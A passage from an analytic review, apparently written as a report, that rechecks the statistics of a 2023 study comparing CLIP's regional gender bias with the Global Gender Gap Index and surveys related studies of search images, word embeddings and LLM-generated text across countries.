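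Scores are usually better than ranks, because many countries in the middle of the table have similar scores. In 2025, Belarus in 54th place and Georgia in 63rd were only 0.7 points apart, while Iceland in first and Finland in second were 4.7 points apart. A rank correlation treats the nine places between Belarus and Georgia as a larger difference than the one place between Iceland and Finland. If a study has to use ranks, for example because a few extreme scores would dominate the result, it should at least check whether the correlation holds when countries within a point of each other count as tied.

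## Comparing bias with the index: CLIP in nine regions

Mandal and colleagues directly tested whether bias tracks gender equality by comparing CLIP's gender bias in nine world regions with the Global Gender Gap Index (GGGI). CLIP is an early model, so their 2023 result is weak evidence about the systems people use now. But they published enough of their figures for others to recheck them, and doing so changes what the study supports.

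### Searching for "man" and "woman" across the world

The study draws on transnational feminism, which stresses how gender inequality differs between parts of the world. OpenAI's bias tests of CLIP used FairFace, whose racial categories come from the US census, with "Southeast Asian" and "Middle Eastern" added. Mandal and colleagues object that such categories reflect a Western view of race, and that "Indian", for example, is a nationality rather than a single ethnicity. They therefore grouped photographs by the region of the search that found them.

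They translated "man" and "woman" into a major language of each region and searched Google Images for the words. They used a VPN to make each search appear to come from that region, and a fresh private browser session to keep earlier searches from affecting the results. They collected 70 photographs of men and 70 of women for each region, 1,260 in all.

It is less clear how distinctive each region's photographs were. In the doctoral thesis that includes the CLIP study, *Auditing Imbalance and Bias in Deep Neural Networks for Multimedia Content Analytics*, Mandal (2024) tested the search method on job titles such as "nurse" and "CEO". Pairs of faces scored 0 if identical and 1 if unrelated. The average was 0.980 within regions and 0.989 across regions, which Mandal takes as evidence that changing the language and location makes a collection more diverse. However, the within-region calculation,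 as the thesis describes it, also compares each of the 20 faces with itself, which always scores 0. Without those comparisons, the within-region average would be about 1.03, higher than the average across regions.

For the CLIP study, Mandal and colleagues used three lists of ten words:

| List | First five words | Last five words |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Positive: trustworthy, educated, smart, confident, achiever | Negative: criminal, terrorist, gangster, drug addict, fraud |
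| Adjectives | Masculine: honorable, dissolute, arrogant, heroic, boyish | Feminine: romantic, submissive, elegant, caring, delicate |
| Occupations | Male-dominated: carpenter, mechanic, mason, architect, mathematician | Female-dominated: midwife, librarian, housekeeper, dancer, teacher |

They put "An image of" before each word and calculated its association score with every photograph. For each word, they averaged the scores over the photographs of each gender in each region, then added up the averages for each group of five words. A typical average is about 0.19, so the totals come to about 0.9.

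In South Asia, for example, men's photographs totalled 1.00 with male-dominated occupations and 0.95 with female-dominated ones. Women's photographs totalled 0.88 and 0.98. The published "gender difference" is then:

|(1.00 + 0.95) − (0.88 + 0.98)| = |1.95 − 1.86| = 0.09

That is less than 0.01 per word. It is also an overall gap with its sign removed, not a stereotype gap.

### Three correlations and their p-values

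Mandal and colleagues correlated this gender difference with the 2022 GGGI and described all three relationships as strong. A negative correlation means the difference tends to be smaller in regions with greater equality. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the two measures were unrelated.

| Word list | Reported correlation | Reported p | Recalculated p for nine regions | 95% interval for the correlation |
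|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | −0.62 | 0.007 | 0.075 | −0.910 to 0.075 |
| Adjectives | −0.84 | 0.003 | 0.005 | −0.97 to −0.40 |
| Occupations | −0.78 | 0.0012 | 0.013 | −0.95 to −0.24 |

The reported p-values do not fit nine data points. The standard test converts a correlation r from n points into a t-value:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With n = 9, a correlation of −0.62 gives t = −2.09 and a p-value of about 0.075. The same correlation would need 17 or 18 points to reach p = 0.007. Misplaced decimal points could explain two of the three discrepancies, since 0.07 and 0.012 would have been about right.

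The intervals come from a similar formula, which first stretches the correlation onto a scale where its error is roughly the same size everywhere:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For the trait words, z is −0.725 and the margin is 0.80. Converted back to correlations, the range runs from a very strong negative correlation to a slight positive one. Because it includes zero, the trait result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The other two results are significant, but with only nine regions, even the result for occupations is compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a very close one.

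### Two regions without an index score

Mandal and colleagues say they used the index score of the country where they ran each search, or the average where they used two countries. They ran the East Asia search in Hong Kong and the Eastern Europe search in Russia. Neither has a score in the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2022* (2022), which lists Russia as not covered and does not rank Hong Kong.

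They may have used other scores for the two regions, such as mainland China's 0.682 for Hong Kong, or left both out. The remaining seven regions give correlations of −0.63, −0.85 and −0.79, almost exactly the published values, so the published results may be based on only those seven. In that case the p-values would be about 0.13, 0.017 and 0.035.

Sub-Saharan Africa's small gap on the trait words also fits the pattern that Mandal and colleagues propose when the region is scored by the countries they searched from. They treat it as an exception because the region "ranks low" on the index. The region as a whole did come sixth of eight, according to the World Economic Forum, but they searched from Kenya, which ranked 57th of 146 countries, and South Africa, which ranked 20th. The average of the two countries' scores is 0.756, the third-highest of the seven. The region's gap on occupations is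 the exception, because at 0.07 it is as large as that of West Asia and North Africa.

South Africa's score may not belong there, because the searches were in Swahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya but not in South Africa. Using Kenya's score alone strengthens the correlation to −0.89 for adjectives and −0.88 for occupations, but weakens it to −0.59 for traits. With so few regions, one choice of country can change a correlation by nearly 0.1.

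Mandal and colleagues name East Asia among the regions with the highest index scores, but the World Economic Forum ranked its East Asia and the Pacific region fifth of eight, and China 102nd. East Asia's small gaps therefore only weakly support the claim, whichever score the researchers used for Hong Kong.

### The same gap in opposite directions

The next table lists the index scores beside both kinds of gap. Mandal and colleagues published the overall gaps without signs, so the signs were calculated from their totals, as were the stereotype gaps. A positive overall gap means that men's photographs matched the ten words better than women's did, and a negative one means the reverse. A positive stereotype gap means that men's photographs leaned further than women's towards the male-typed words.

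| Region and search location | GGGI 2022 | Overall gap: traits | Overall gap: adjectives | Overall gap: occupations | Stereotype gap: adjectives | Stereotype gap: occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe (UK) | 0.780 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| North America (USA) | 0.769 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (Kenya, South Africa) | 0.756 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
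| Latin America (Mexico, Colombia) | 0.737 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| South-East Asia (Indonesia) | 0.697 | −0.10 | −0.09 | +0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| West Asia and North Africa (Egypt, UAE) | 0.676 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| South Asia (India) | 0.629 | −0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| East Asia (Hong Kong) | None | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Eastern Europe (Russia) | None | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

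South Asia and the West Asia and North Africa region have the two lowest index scores and share the largest overall gap on adjectives, 0.10. In South Asia, men's photographs matched the adjectives better than women's, while in West Asia and North Africa women's matched them better. The same happens with occupations. Comparing only the size of the gaps therefore hides that they run in opposite directions.

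The study's text also does not match its table in places. Mandal and colleagues write that the gap on traits is largest in South Asia and in the West Asia and North Africa region, but South-East Asia's is larger than either. They describe Europe's gap as one of the smallest, but Western Europe's, at 0.07, is more than twice Sub-Saharan Africa's and far above Latin America's 0.01.

The stereotype gap ranks the regions differently. North America, represented by photographs from a US search, has the highest gap for both adjectives (0.10) and occupations (0.16), which is not what we would expect if bias followed the index. South Asia has the lowest gap for adjectives (0.00), and there CLIP matched even the feminine adjectives better with men's photographs than with women's. For occupations, South Asia, Latin America, and West Asia and North Africa are all within 0.03 of North America.

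One possible reason is that CLIP learned mainly from English-language web pages and so has stronger associations for American pictures. Another is that a US search for "woman" returns more conventionally feminine portraits than the other searches. The published totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

These are the correlations with the index for the seven regions that have scores, and for six regions once South Asia, the lowest-scoring, is left out:

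| Measure | Seven regions | Without South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gap without signs, traits | −0.63 | −0.55 |
| Overall gap without signs, adjectives | −0.85 | −0.84 |
| Overall gap without signs, occupations | −0.79 | −0.62 |
| Overall gap with signs, traits | +0.83 | +0.85 |
| Overall gap with signs, adjectives | −0.20 | +0.84 |
| Overall gap with signs, occupations | −0.08 | +0.53 |
| Stereotype gap, adjectives | +0.40 | 0.00 |
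| Stereotype gap, occupations | −0.26 | +0.01 |

Men's and women's photographs differed more in how well they matched the words where the index was lower. Anyone can reproduce this published pattern from the table, and it doesn't depend on South Asia alone. But when the differences keep their signs, the correlation for adjectives changes from −0.20 to +0.84 if one region is removed. For traits, the signed correlation is strong and stable, with women's photographs matching the words better than men's in less equal regions. This holds for "trustworthy" and "smart" as well as "criminal", so it is hard to call it a bias against women.

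Stereotype bias shows no sign of tracking the index. The correlation for adjectives has the opposite sign from what tracking would predict, the one for occupations is weak, and both disappear when South Asia is excluded. But seven data points are too few to rule tracking out. The 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.89 for adjectives and from −0.85 to 0.61 for occupations.

The finding that CLIP stereotypes occupations does hold up. Male-dominated jobs matched men's photographs better than women's in all nine regions, and female-dominated jobs matched women's better in seven, with ties in East and South-East Asia. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias with a different method in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. For each of 374 words, they used CLIP models to retrieve the 100 closest faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced across seven racial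 groups. Of their ten categories of words, occupations showed by far the most gender bias.

They also found that OpenCLIP, a version trained on public data, returned Indian women for more than half of its top 100 results for "homemaker". With 14 combinations of race and gender, an even split would give each about 7%. The homemaker result agrees with the 2023 study, in which women's photographs from South, East and South-East Asia matched "midwife", "housekeeper" and "librarian" most closely. CLIP may well encode strong stereotypes about Indian women in particular, but the results for North America show that such stereotypes don't produce a regional ranking that follows the index.

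### Totals that stop at 1.00

Each stereotype gap combines four totals rounded to two decimals. Each total can be off by 0.005, so rounding alone can move a gap by up to 0.02. This could reduce North America's lead on adjectives to a tie, but not reverse it, because its gap could be as low as 0.08 and the next-highest as high as 0.08. On occupations, rounding could change the order of the four regions with the largest gaps.

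Other errors are larger. An appendix gives the average score for each trait word to three decimals, and these scores sometimes add up to a different total from the one in the main table. For women in Western Europe, Mandal and colleagues list scores of 0.185, 0.194, 0.171, 0.188 and 0.190 with the negative words, which add up to 0.928, but the main table has 0.90. With the appendix figures, Western Europe's gap on traits is 0.041 instead of 0.07, close to Sub-Saharan Africa's 0.032, so an arithmetic error accounts for most of the apparent exception.

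For women in West Asia and North Africa, the negative words add up to 1.024 in the appendix but 1.00 in the main table. No total in the main table exceeds 1.00, and 12 of the 36 occupation totals are exactly 1.00. A sum of five association scores has no natural limit of 1.00, so it looks as if the totals were capped. The effect is worst for East Asia and South-East Asia, where three of each region's four occupation totals are 1.00. Their stereotype gaps are the two smallest of the nine, but could be quite different in the original data. The appendix covers only the trait words, so the published figures aren't enough to check this.

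Correcting the trait totals strengthens the correlation between the unsigned gap and the index for the seven regions from −0.63 to −0.74 (p ≈ 0.055), which helps the published claim in one respect.

Another of the study's observations does worse. Mandal and colleagues subtracted the total for negative words from the total for positive ones and got zero for women from Europe, North America and East Asia, which they read as neutral. They contrast this with negative results elsewhere. The appendix gives these values:

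| Region | Women: positive minus negative | Men: positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| North America | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.005 | −0.016 |
| South Asia | −0.013 | −0.053 |
| Western Europe | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Latin America | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| South-East Asia | −0.051 | −0.041 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.054 | −0.046 |
| West Asia and North Africa | −0.066 | −0.070 |

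Photographs of women from Western Europe leaned further towards the negative words than those of women from South Asia. Men's photographs showed much the same regional pattern as women's. CLIP matched photographs from West Asia and North Africa with negative words whether they showed women or men. This serious bias is more about region, ethnicity or religion than gender.

Mandal concludes in the thesis that images of women from more equal countries were more similar to positive words, but the data in the 2023 appendix suggest the opposite. The total similarity of women's photographs to positive words was 0.906 in the UK search and 0.958 in the searches from Egypt and the UAE, and its correlation with the index over the seven regions is −0.53. If the conclusion refers to similarity to positive words minus similarity to negative words, the correlation has the expected sign but is only 0.19.

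The study gives no margins of error for the gaps but reports that the standard deviation of all scores was below 0.015. If this is the spread among individual photographs, an average over 70 of them has a standard error of up to 0.0018 per word. For a gap that adds up the scores for ten words and compares two genders, the standard error could be about 0.008 if the scores vary independently, or 0.025 if they rise and fall together. They probably vary partly together, since a sharp portrait tends to match many captions better. A difference such as 0.04 against 0.03 between two regions could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0.00 and 0.10 on adjectives probably isn't.

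### Headscarves and the word "terrorist"

Of the ten trait words, scores for "terrorist" differed most between regions. Women's photographs from West Asia and North Africa scored 0.242 on average and those from South-East Asia 0.234, compared with 0.194 for Western Europe. The word scored highest for women in eight of the nine regions, including the UK and US searches, so a high score means little except in comparison with other regions.

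Mandal and colleagues noticed that Islam is the main religion in the two regions with the highest scores and looked for a visual cause. They built a simple question-answering tool from CLIP and applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. They gave the tool a picture of two women from West Asia and North Africa, one wearing a hijab, and asked "Who is the terrorist?" The heatmap was stronger over the woman in the hijab. They report that photographs of women in headscarves were generally more likely to be labeled "terrorist".

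The example is disturbing, but it is weak evidence. The question presupposes that someone in the picture is a terrorist, so the tool has to highlight something. The women also differ in more than their headscarves. Mandal and colleagues don't report how many photographs showed a hijab or how those scored against the rest. A stronger test would compare women with and without headscarves from the same search, or compare versions of the same photograph with a headscarf edited in or out.

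The regional part of the finding has better support. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how many standard deviations a word's average score for one group was above its average for everyone else. In OpenCLIP, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces, by far the highest value for any crime-related word among the racial groups they list. When they searched for "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men.

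The two studies differ on gender. In the 2023 study, the women of West Asia and North Africa scored higher than the men (0.242 against 0.229), while Hamidieh and colleagues found a much stronger association for men. Clothing could explain the difference if an Arabic search for "woman" returns more headscarves than FairFace contains, but neither study counted headscarves. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. The adjustment strengthened the association with "terrorist" for Middle Eastern men and weakened it for Middle Eastern women. A measure that only compares women with men could therefore miss a change that worsens the stereotype for one ethnic group, or even score it as an improvement.

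National gender equality does not explain any of these results well. Indonesia scores higher on the index than India, yet photographs of women from the Indonesian search matched "terrorist" more closely than those from the Indian search (0.234 against 0.214). Mandal and colleagues attribute the results to English-language web data, which is a more convincing explanation.

### Unequal training data or unequal test photographs

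Mandal and colleagues cautiously suggest that inequality reached CLIP through the web content in its training data. But inequality could also have affected the result more directly, through the test photographs, which came from the web too. If Indian websites show women and men in more different settings than British ones do, as in the earlier wedding example, the overall gap for India could be larger even in a model trained on no Indian pictures. Such a gap would not mean that CLIP had learned more bias about India.

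If the test photographs cause the regional differences, those differences should shrink when women and men appear in matching settings. If the training data causes them, they should remain, and they should be larger for stereotyped words than for words in general. They aren't larger for stereotyped words, which counts slightly against the training-data explanation. As Mandal and colleagues point out, the regions with small gaps are also mostly richer, and wealth could produce the same correlation.

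Newer models could give different results in either direction. Mandal's thesis repeats the 2023 table and correlations without testing a later model. The four versions of CLIP that Hamidieh and colleagues tested differed clearly, with OpenCLIP showing the most gender bias and the least racial bias. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Wolfe and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models in 2024 and concluded that models trained on more data reproduce society's biases more faithfully. If so, a larger model might track real inequality better than the original CLIP did.

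The study would be easy to rerun because Mandal has made the 1,260 photographs public, but a rerun would need more countries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.62 at the 5% level, a study needs about 18 countries. To detect a weaker but still notable correlation of −0.4, it needs about 47.

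## Checking whether online images and text follow national inequality

A country's inequality can make a model more biased only if it shows up in the images and text people put online. Researchers can check this without a vision-language model by counting women in search results or measuring which words appear near "woman" and "man". Such studies cover dozens of countries, whereas the CLIP audit covered nine regions.

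### Searching for "person" in 52 countries

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word "person" in each country's main language, using a VPN as in the CLIP audit. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis counted the women and men in the first 100 results. "Person" has the same form for both sexes even in gendered languages such as Spanish (*la persona*), whereas a Spanish search for "doctor" has to use either *el doctor* or *la doctora*.

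Vlasceanu and Amodio compared the share of men to each country's gender inequality, calculated as 1 minus its 2020 GGGI score. They repeated the test three months later with a different assistant.

| | August 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 52 |
| Correlation between inequality and share of men | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| p-value | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| Coefficient after adjusting for women's share of the population | 0.40 | 0.49 |

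In both rounds, less equal countries tended to have more men in their results. The correlation is moderate, at 0.50, so inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results in Hungary and Turkey, about 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

The adjustment for population matters because men far outnumber women in some countries, such as Gulf states with many male migrant workers. Pictures that show mostly men could be accurate there. Grammatical gender doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, since the share of men did not differ significantly between languages with and without gendered nouns.

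The search results were also unstable, which probably weakened the correlation. Among the 30 countries in both rounds, the August and November shares correlated at only 0.60. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without that noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability = 0.50 / √0.60 = 0.65

This assumes that every change between the rounds was noise and that the index itself has no error.

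Other problems could make the published correlation too strong. Countries that share a language may also share many search results, so the 52 countries may provide fewer than 52 independent observations. The main analyses do not adjust for national wealth. Results also vary by search engine. *Representativeness and face-ism* compares Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex, and reports that Bing and Yandex were particularly biased towards men for gender-neutral searches. Some of the differences between countries could therefore come from how Google ranks pictures rather than from the pictures available.

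The study tests image search, not a vision-language model. A search engine finds and ranks existing pictures, so its results are closer to the material developers use to build training sets than to a trained model's output.

### From search results to hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such results influence people. They asked 130 Americans about four little-known jobs: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Participants saw mock search results for each job. Some showed 90% men, like the "person" results for Hungary, and others showed equal numbers of women and men, like those for Iceland.

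Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly assumed these workers were men. After a balanced page, they named a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% after a page of mostly men. When they had to hire either a man or a woman, the balanced pages made them about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman. In two more experiments, pages with 70% women, like the Belgian results, shifted expectations towards women.

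The effect would probably be smaller for familiar jobs, because people already have firm ideas about them. Participants also answered the same questions right before and after seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, the experiments show that influence could run both ways. Inequality may lead to male-dominated search results, which may lead employers to hire fewer women. A correlation between countries cannot distinguish these two effects.

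### Legislators in 84 parliamentary chambers

Women are about half of the population almost everywhere, but their share of parliamentary seats varies widely. Searching for images of legislators therefore tests whether women's share of the results matches their share of seats, as well as whether countries rank in the same order on both.

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched Google Images for the names of 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries, adding the word "person" to avoid pictures of buildings. They collected 6,363 images and used Amazon's Rekognition software to classify the gender of the people in them.

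Women made up 29.2% of the people pictured for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, slightly more than the 26.7% of seats they held worldwide. Their share in the pictures correlated with their share of seats at 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper chambers. The pictures showed significantly too few women for 20 chambers and significantly too many for 21. The other 43 chambers had no significant difference, but the margins of error were wide. For the US Senate, the estimated shortfall was 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.07 to 11.6.

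In 2024, Rohrbach and colleagues ran 4,400 automated image searches for 20 legislative chambers in 11 countries. Each extra percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with half a point more women in the pictures, so a 40-point difference between two chambers would appear as only 20 points. The interval around this estimate is narrow (0.46 to 0.53) because it draws on thousands of searches, but repeating a search does not add chambers. Across the 20 chambers, the simple correlation was 0.33, which is not significant.

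Classification errors could also affect the comparison, since Amazon's software was less accurate on women from the Global South in the earlier test on cricketers. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the classifications closely matched their own labels on a sample of 300, but overall agreement can be high even when accuracy is lower in some regions.

The abstract of the 2024 preprint *Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova) emphasized that search engines under-represent women. The published article concludes that the search results show fewer women than men but, on average, accurately mirror parliaments. The published conclusion fits the data better. The pictures partly track women's share of seats, most likely because photographs of a parliament show its members. A model trained on these pictures could therefore show few women among a country's legislators without adding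 any stereotype.

### English tweets from 99 countries

Contrastive models and image generators learn from captions as well as pictures, so differences in how people write about women could also affect them. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) studied such differences in English-language tweets from 2018. They trained a separate set of word vectors for each of 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

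To measure bias, they averaged the vectors of female words into one vector, f, and those of male words into another, m. They then calculated how far each word w in a themed list leaned from male towards female:

lean = w · (f − m) / ‖f − m‖

They averaged this over the list and compared it with the 18 scores and indicators in the 2018 GGGI data. The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation between countries that a straight-line fit accounts for.

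| Words | National measure | R² | Direction in more equal countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ("minister", "parliament") | Overall index | 0.30 | Words lean more female |
| Workplace | Professional and technical workers | 0.27 | Words lean more female |
| Community ("society", "welfare") | Economic subindex | 0.33 | Words lean less female |
| Childcare | Overall index | 0.01 | Almost no relationship |

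Four lists of random words never exceeded an R² of 0.09. The link between government words and equality may arise because people who tweet about a female minister write "she" near "minister". In the United States, the strongest result was an R² of 0.51 between the pay gap and threat words such as "dangerous" and "toxic", which were more closely associated with women in states where women earned less relative to men.

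Friedman and colleagues analyzed only English tweets, which avoids the grammatical differences that complicate comparisons between languages. However, people who tweet in English from Brazil or Japan may not write like most of their compatriots. The study also reported 162 combinations of themed words and national measures, so some would look strong by chance. In addition, the researchers used a fifth of the countries to choose the best words from each list, then included those countries when calculating R², which tends to inflate the results. The overall pattern is plausible, but the individual figures are probably too high.

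### Stronger stereotypes in richer countries

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, found the opposite pattern for a different kind of bias. Napp measured how strongly text in about 80 languages linked men with careers, maths and science, and women with family and the arts, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Napp matched each language to the country whose residents contribute most to its Wikipedia, so English represents the United States.

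Across 63 countries, the combined stereotype score correlated at 0.54 with national income and 0.67 with individualism, a survey-based measure of how far a culture puts the individual before the group. For example, the career–family score was 0.042 for English and −0.003 for Bengali, which represents Bangladesh. Stereotypes were also stronger where the GGGI was higher, with a correlation of about 0.3. This correlation mostly disappeared after Napp controlled for income or individualism, so equality itself may have little effect on the stereotypes.

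Part of the pattern could come from the amount of text. Languages with few web pages tend to produce less accurate word vectors, which can make a real stereotype look weaker than it is. Napp acknowledges that the volume of text depends on economic development, but found the same pattern among the largest contributors to Wikipedia. The word lists are a more serious problem, because Napp translated them from an English-language psychological test. They may capture American stereotypes better than Bangladeshi ones.

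The pattern is similar for physical appearance. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* reports that text from more developed countries links women more strongly with beauty, relative to qualities such as talent or strength.

The table puts these results beside the others. For comparison, it converts the R² for government words to a correlation.

| Study | Measure | Correlation with equality | Less bias in more equal countries? |
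|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Share of men in images of a "person" | −0.47 and −0.50 | Yes |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | Share of women in images of legislators | 0.38 and 0.57, with women's share of seats | Yes |
| Friedman and colleagues | Female lean of government words | 0.55 | Yes |
| Napp | Career, maths and science stereotypes in text | About 0.3 | No |

These findings are compatible because a country's websites can show as many women as men while presenting the women mostly as mothers and nurses. Napp suggests that treating men as the default "person" could be more common in poorer, less individualistic countries even if stereotypes about careers are weaker there. Similarly, the overall gap in the CLIP audit shrank as equality rose, but the stereotype gap did not.

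The medium could also explain the difference, because Napp studied text while the two search studies used images. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the growth of images online makes gender bias worse. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure job stereotypes, not just the number of women, in each country's online images.

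### The gender-equality paradox and its critics

Napp's result is part of a wider debate about the "gender-equality paradox", the finding that some differences between women and men are larger in richer or more gender-equal countries. The best-known example is a 2018 paper by Stoet and Geary on degrees in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). According to *Mind the gender gap*, Stoet and Geary linked data from 67 countries to the GGGI and found that women were most under-represented in some of the most equal countries, such as Finland, Norway and Sweden.

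If the paradox is real and carries over to images, an accurate model would show stronger job stereotypes for more equal countries, which is the opposite of the tracking claim.

One explanation is that women and men have different innate preferences, which they can follow more freely in equal and prosperous societies. Another is that stereotypes are stronger in those societies. Breda and colleagues (2020) used questionnaires from the 2012 PISA tests of 15-year-olds and found that the stereotype that maths is not for girls was more common in more developed countries. Napp suggests this is because people in a country that treats women and men similarly may assume that a woman who avoids maths is expressing her own preference, while people elsewhere may assume that she is doing what others expect of her.

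Critics object first to how Stoet and Geary measured women's participation. For each country, they took the percentage of female graduates with STEM degrees (a) and the percentage of male graduates with STEM degrees (b), then calculated:

propensity = a / (a + b)

Suppose a country has 200 female and 100 male graduates, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men studied STEM. The formula gives 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, although women are 20 of the 50 STEM graduates, or 40%. Richardson et al. (2020) point out that women earned 53.6% of STEM degrees in Algeria, but the published score was 40.7.

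Richardson et al. repeated the analysis with women's actual share of STEM degrees and the Basic Index of Gender Inequality. The correlation weakened from −0.47 to −0.075, which is not significant. But they changed the outcome, the index and the set of countries at the same time, and the new index leaves out work and politics. Stoet and Geary replied in *The Gender-Equality Paradox Is Part of a Bigger Phenomenon* that their formula adjusts for differences in how many women and men attend college. That adjustment is reasonable for studying preferences, but the actual share is the better comparison for an image test, because a photograph of a graduating class shows how many women are there.

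The second objection, which Berggren and Bergh make in *Simpson's Gender-Equality Paradox*, is that comparisons between countries can confuse equality with other features of Western culture. Many of the most equal countries are Western, so anything common in the West will tend to correlate with equality. Researchers also developed many of their measures in the West. According to Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025), Berggren concludes that such studies provide very poor evidence about the effects of equality, and recommends following countries over time or using natural experiments.

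A third criticism concerns the usual method of subtracting women's average score from men's and correlating the difference with an equality index. Ville-Juhani Ilmarinen calls this method "highly misleading" in the University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox*. The difference alone does not show whether women's scores, men's scores or both vary with equality. Tests of AI models that report only a gap between women and men have the same weakness.

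The paradox also doesn't apply to every trait. A review of 54 articles found that gender differences in personality were larger in countries with better living conditions, while those in maths and partner preferences were smaller (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, 2024).

These objections mostly undermine the claim that equality causes larger differences between women and men. They matter less for Napp's description of the text, and a model trained on stereotyped text can learn the stereotypes whatever caused them. But the point about Western measures also applies to Napp's translated word lists, so the direction of the result is more reliable for familiar Western stereotypes than for gender bias in general.

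### One model writing in fifteen languages

If a model absorbed each society's inequality through its language, its writing should be more biased in the languages of less equal countries. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, tested this with GPT-5-mini. They asked it for persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and changed only whether the coworker was female or male. A second model, GPT-4o, compared each pair of messages on 19 features, including warmth and directness. The gender gap was the sum of the average differences across features, ignoring direction.

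The stereotypes were similar across languages. Messages to women tended to be warmer and more polite, and messages to men more direct. Pauli and colleagues matched 15 languages to countries where at least 75% of native speakers use the language and where at least 75% of the language's speakers live. They found no correlation between the gender gap and the Gender Inequality Index. Chinese had a significantly larger gap than every other language except English, although China's inequality score ranks in the middle among the 15 countries.

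This is only weak evidence that the model's bias does not track national inequality. With 15 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.50 about half the time. The measured gap also depended on the language. When the researchers translated the Vietnamese messages into English and scored them again, the gap changed by about 52%. All the requests were in English, which may have encouraged the model to apply the same stereotypes everywhere. GPT-5-mini wrote the messages from text prompts alone, so the result may not hold for images.

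### From captions to CLIP

The best evidence that training data shapes a model's gender bias comes from LAION-400M, a dataset of image–caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl, the archive Napp also used. Girrbach and colleagues compared how often women appear with each social category in this data to how strongly CLIP associates that category with women (see the opening section).

The data contains more men than women. Of the people that Girrbach and colleagues' software detected, 42% were men, 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. The researchers think this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default. If so, a model could associate "person" with men for every country simply because its training data contains more men overall.

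A straight line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias between categories, depending on the test photographs, and for 63–64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's. Allowing the line to curve added only one to three percentage points. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though it was weaker for a list with more general words, such as adjectives, which often appear in captions that aren't about people.

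The 60–70% figure measures how well the data predicts which categories lean male or female, not how much of the bias in each category the data caused. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations. For example, a model might link "surgeon" with men partly because the word often appears near "chief", even in captions without any men. Training choices and errors in measuring bias could also contribute. Changing the data and retraining CLIP would test cause and effect more directly, but Girrbach and colleagues studied existing models.

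They also have less evidence about the people regional tests most need to cover. White people were the largest group, about four times as numerous as the next largest, while Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each appeared in only a small fraction of images. The researchers tried to predict racial bias in the same way, but the results were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

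In the data, people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as expected from their overall share. This helps explain why the CLIP audit found that photographs from West Asia and North Africa matched "terrorist" unusually well.

### How much could survive the whole chain

The evidence links national inequality to online images when researchers count how many women appear. In text, the direction of the link depends on which bias is measured. Words about government lean more female in more equal countries, but stereotypes about careers, maths and science are stronger there. There is also good evidence that models learn gender associations from their training data. But none of these studies tested whether differences between countries remain after developers collect web pages and filter them, often by language.

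Even if every link holds, the final correlation could be weak. When each stage affects only the next, and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlations multiply. Suppose inequality correlates with online images at 0.50, as in the second round of "person" searches, and the training data correlates with the model's bias at 0.80, as in LAION-400M. If the training data matched the search results perfectly, the correlation between inequality and the model's bias would be:

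0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

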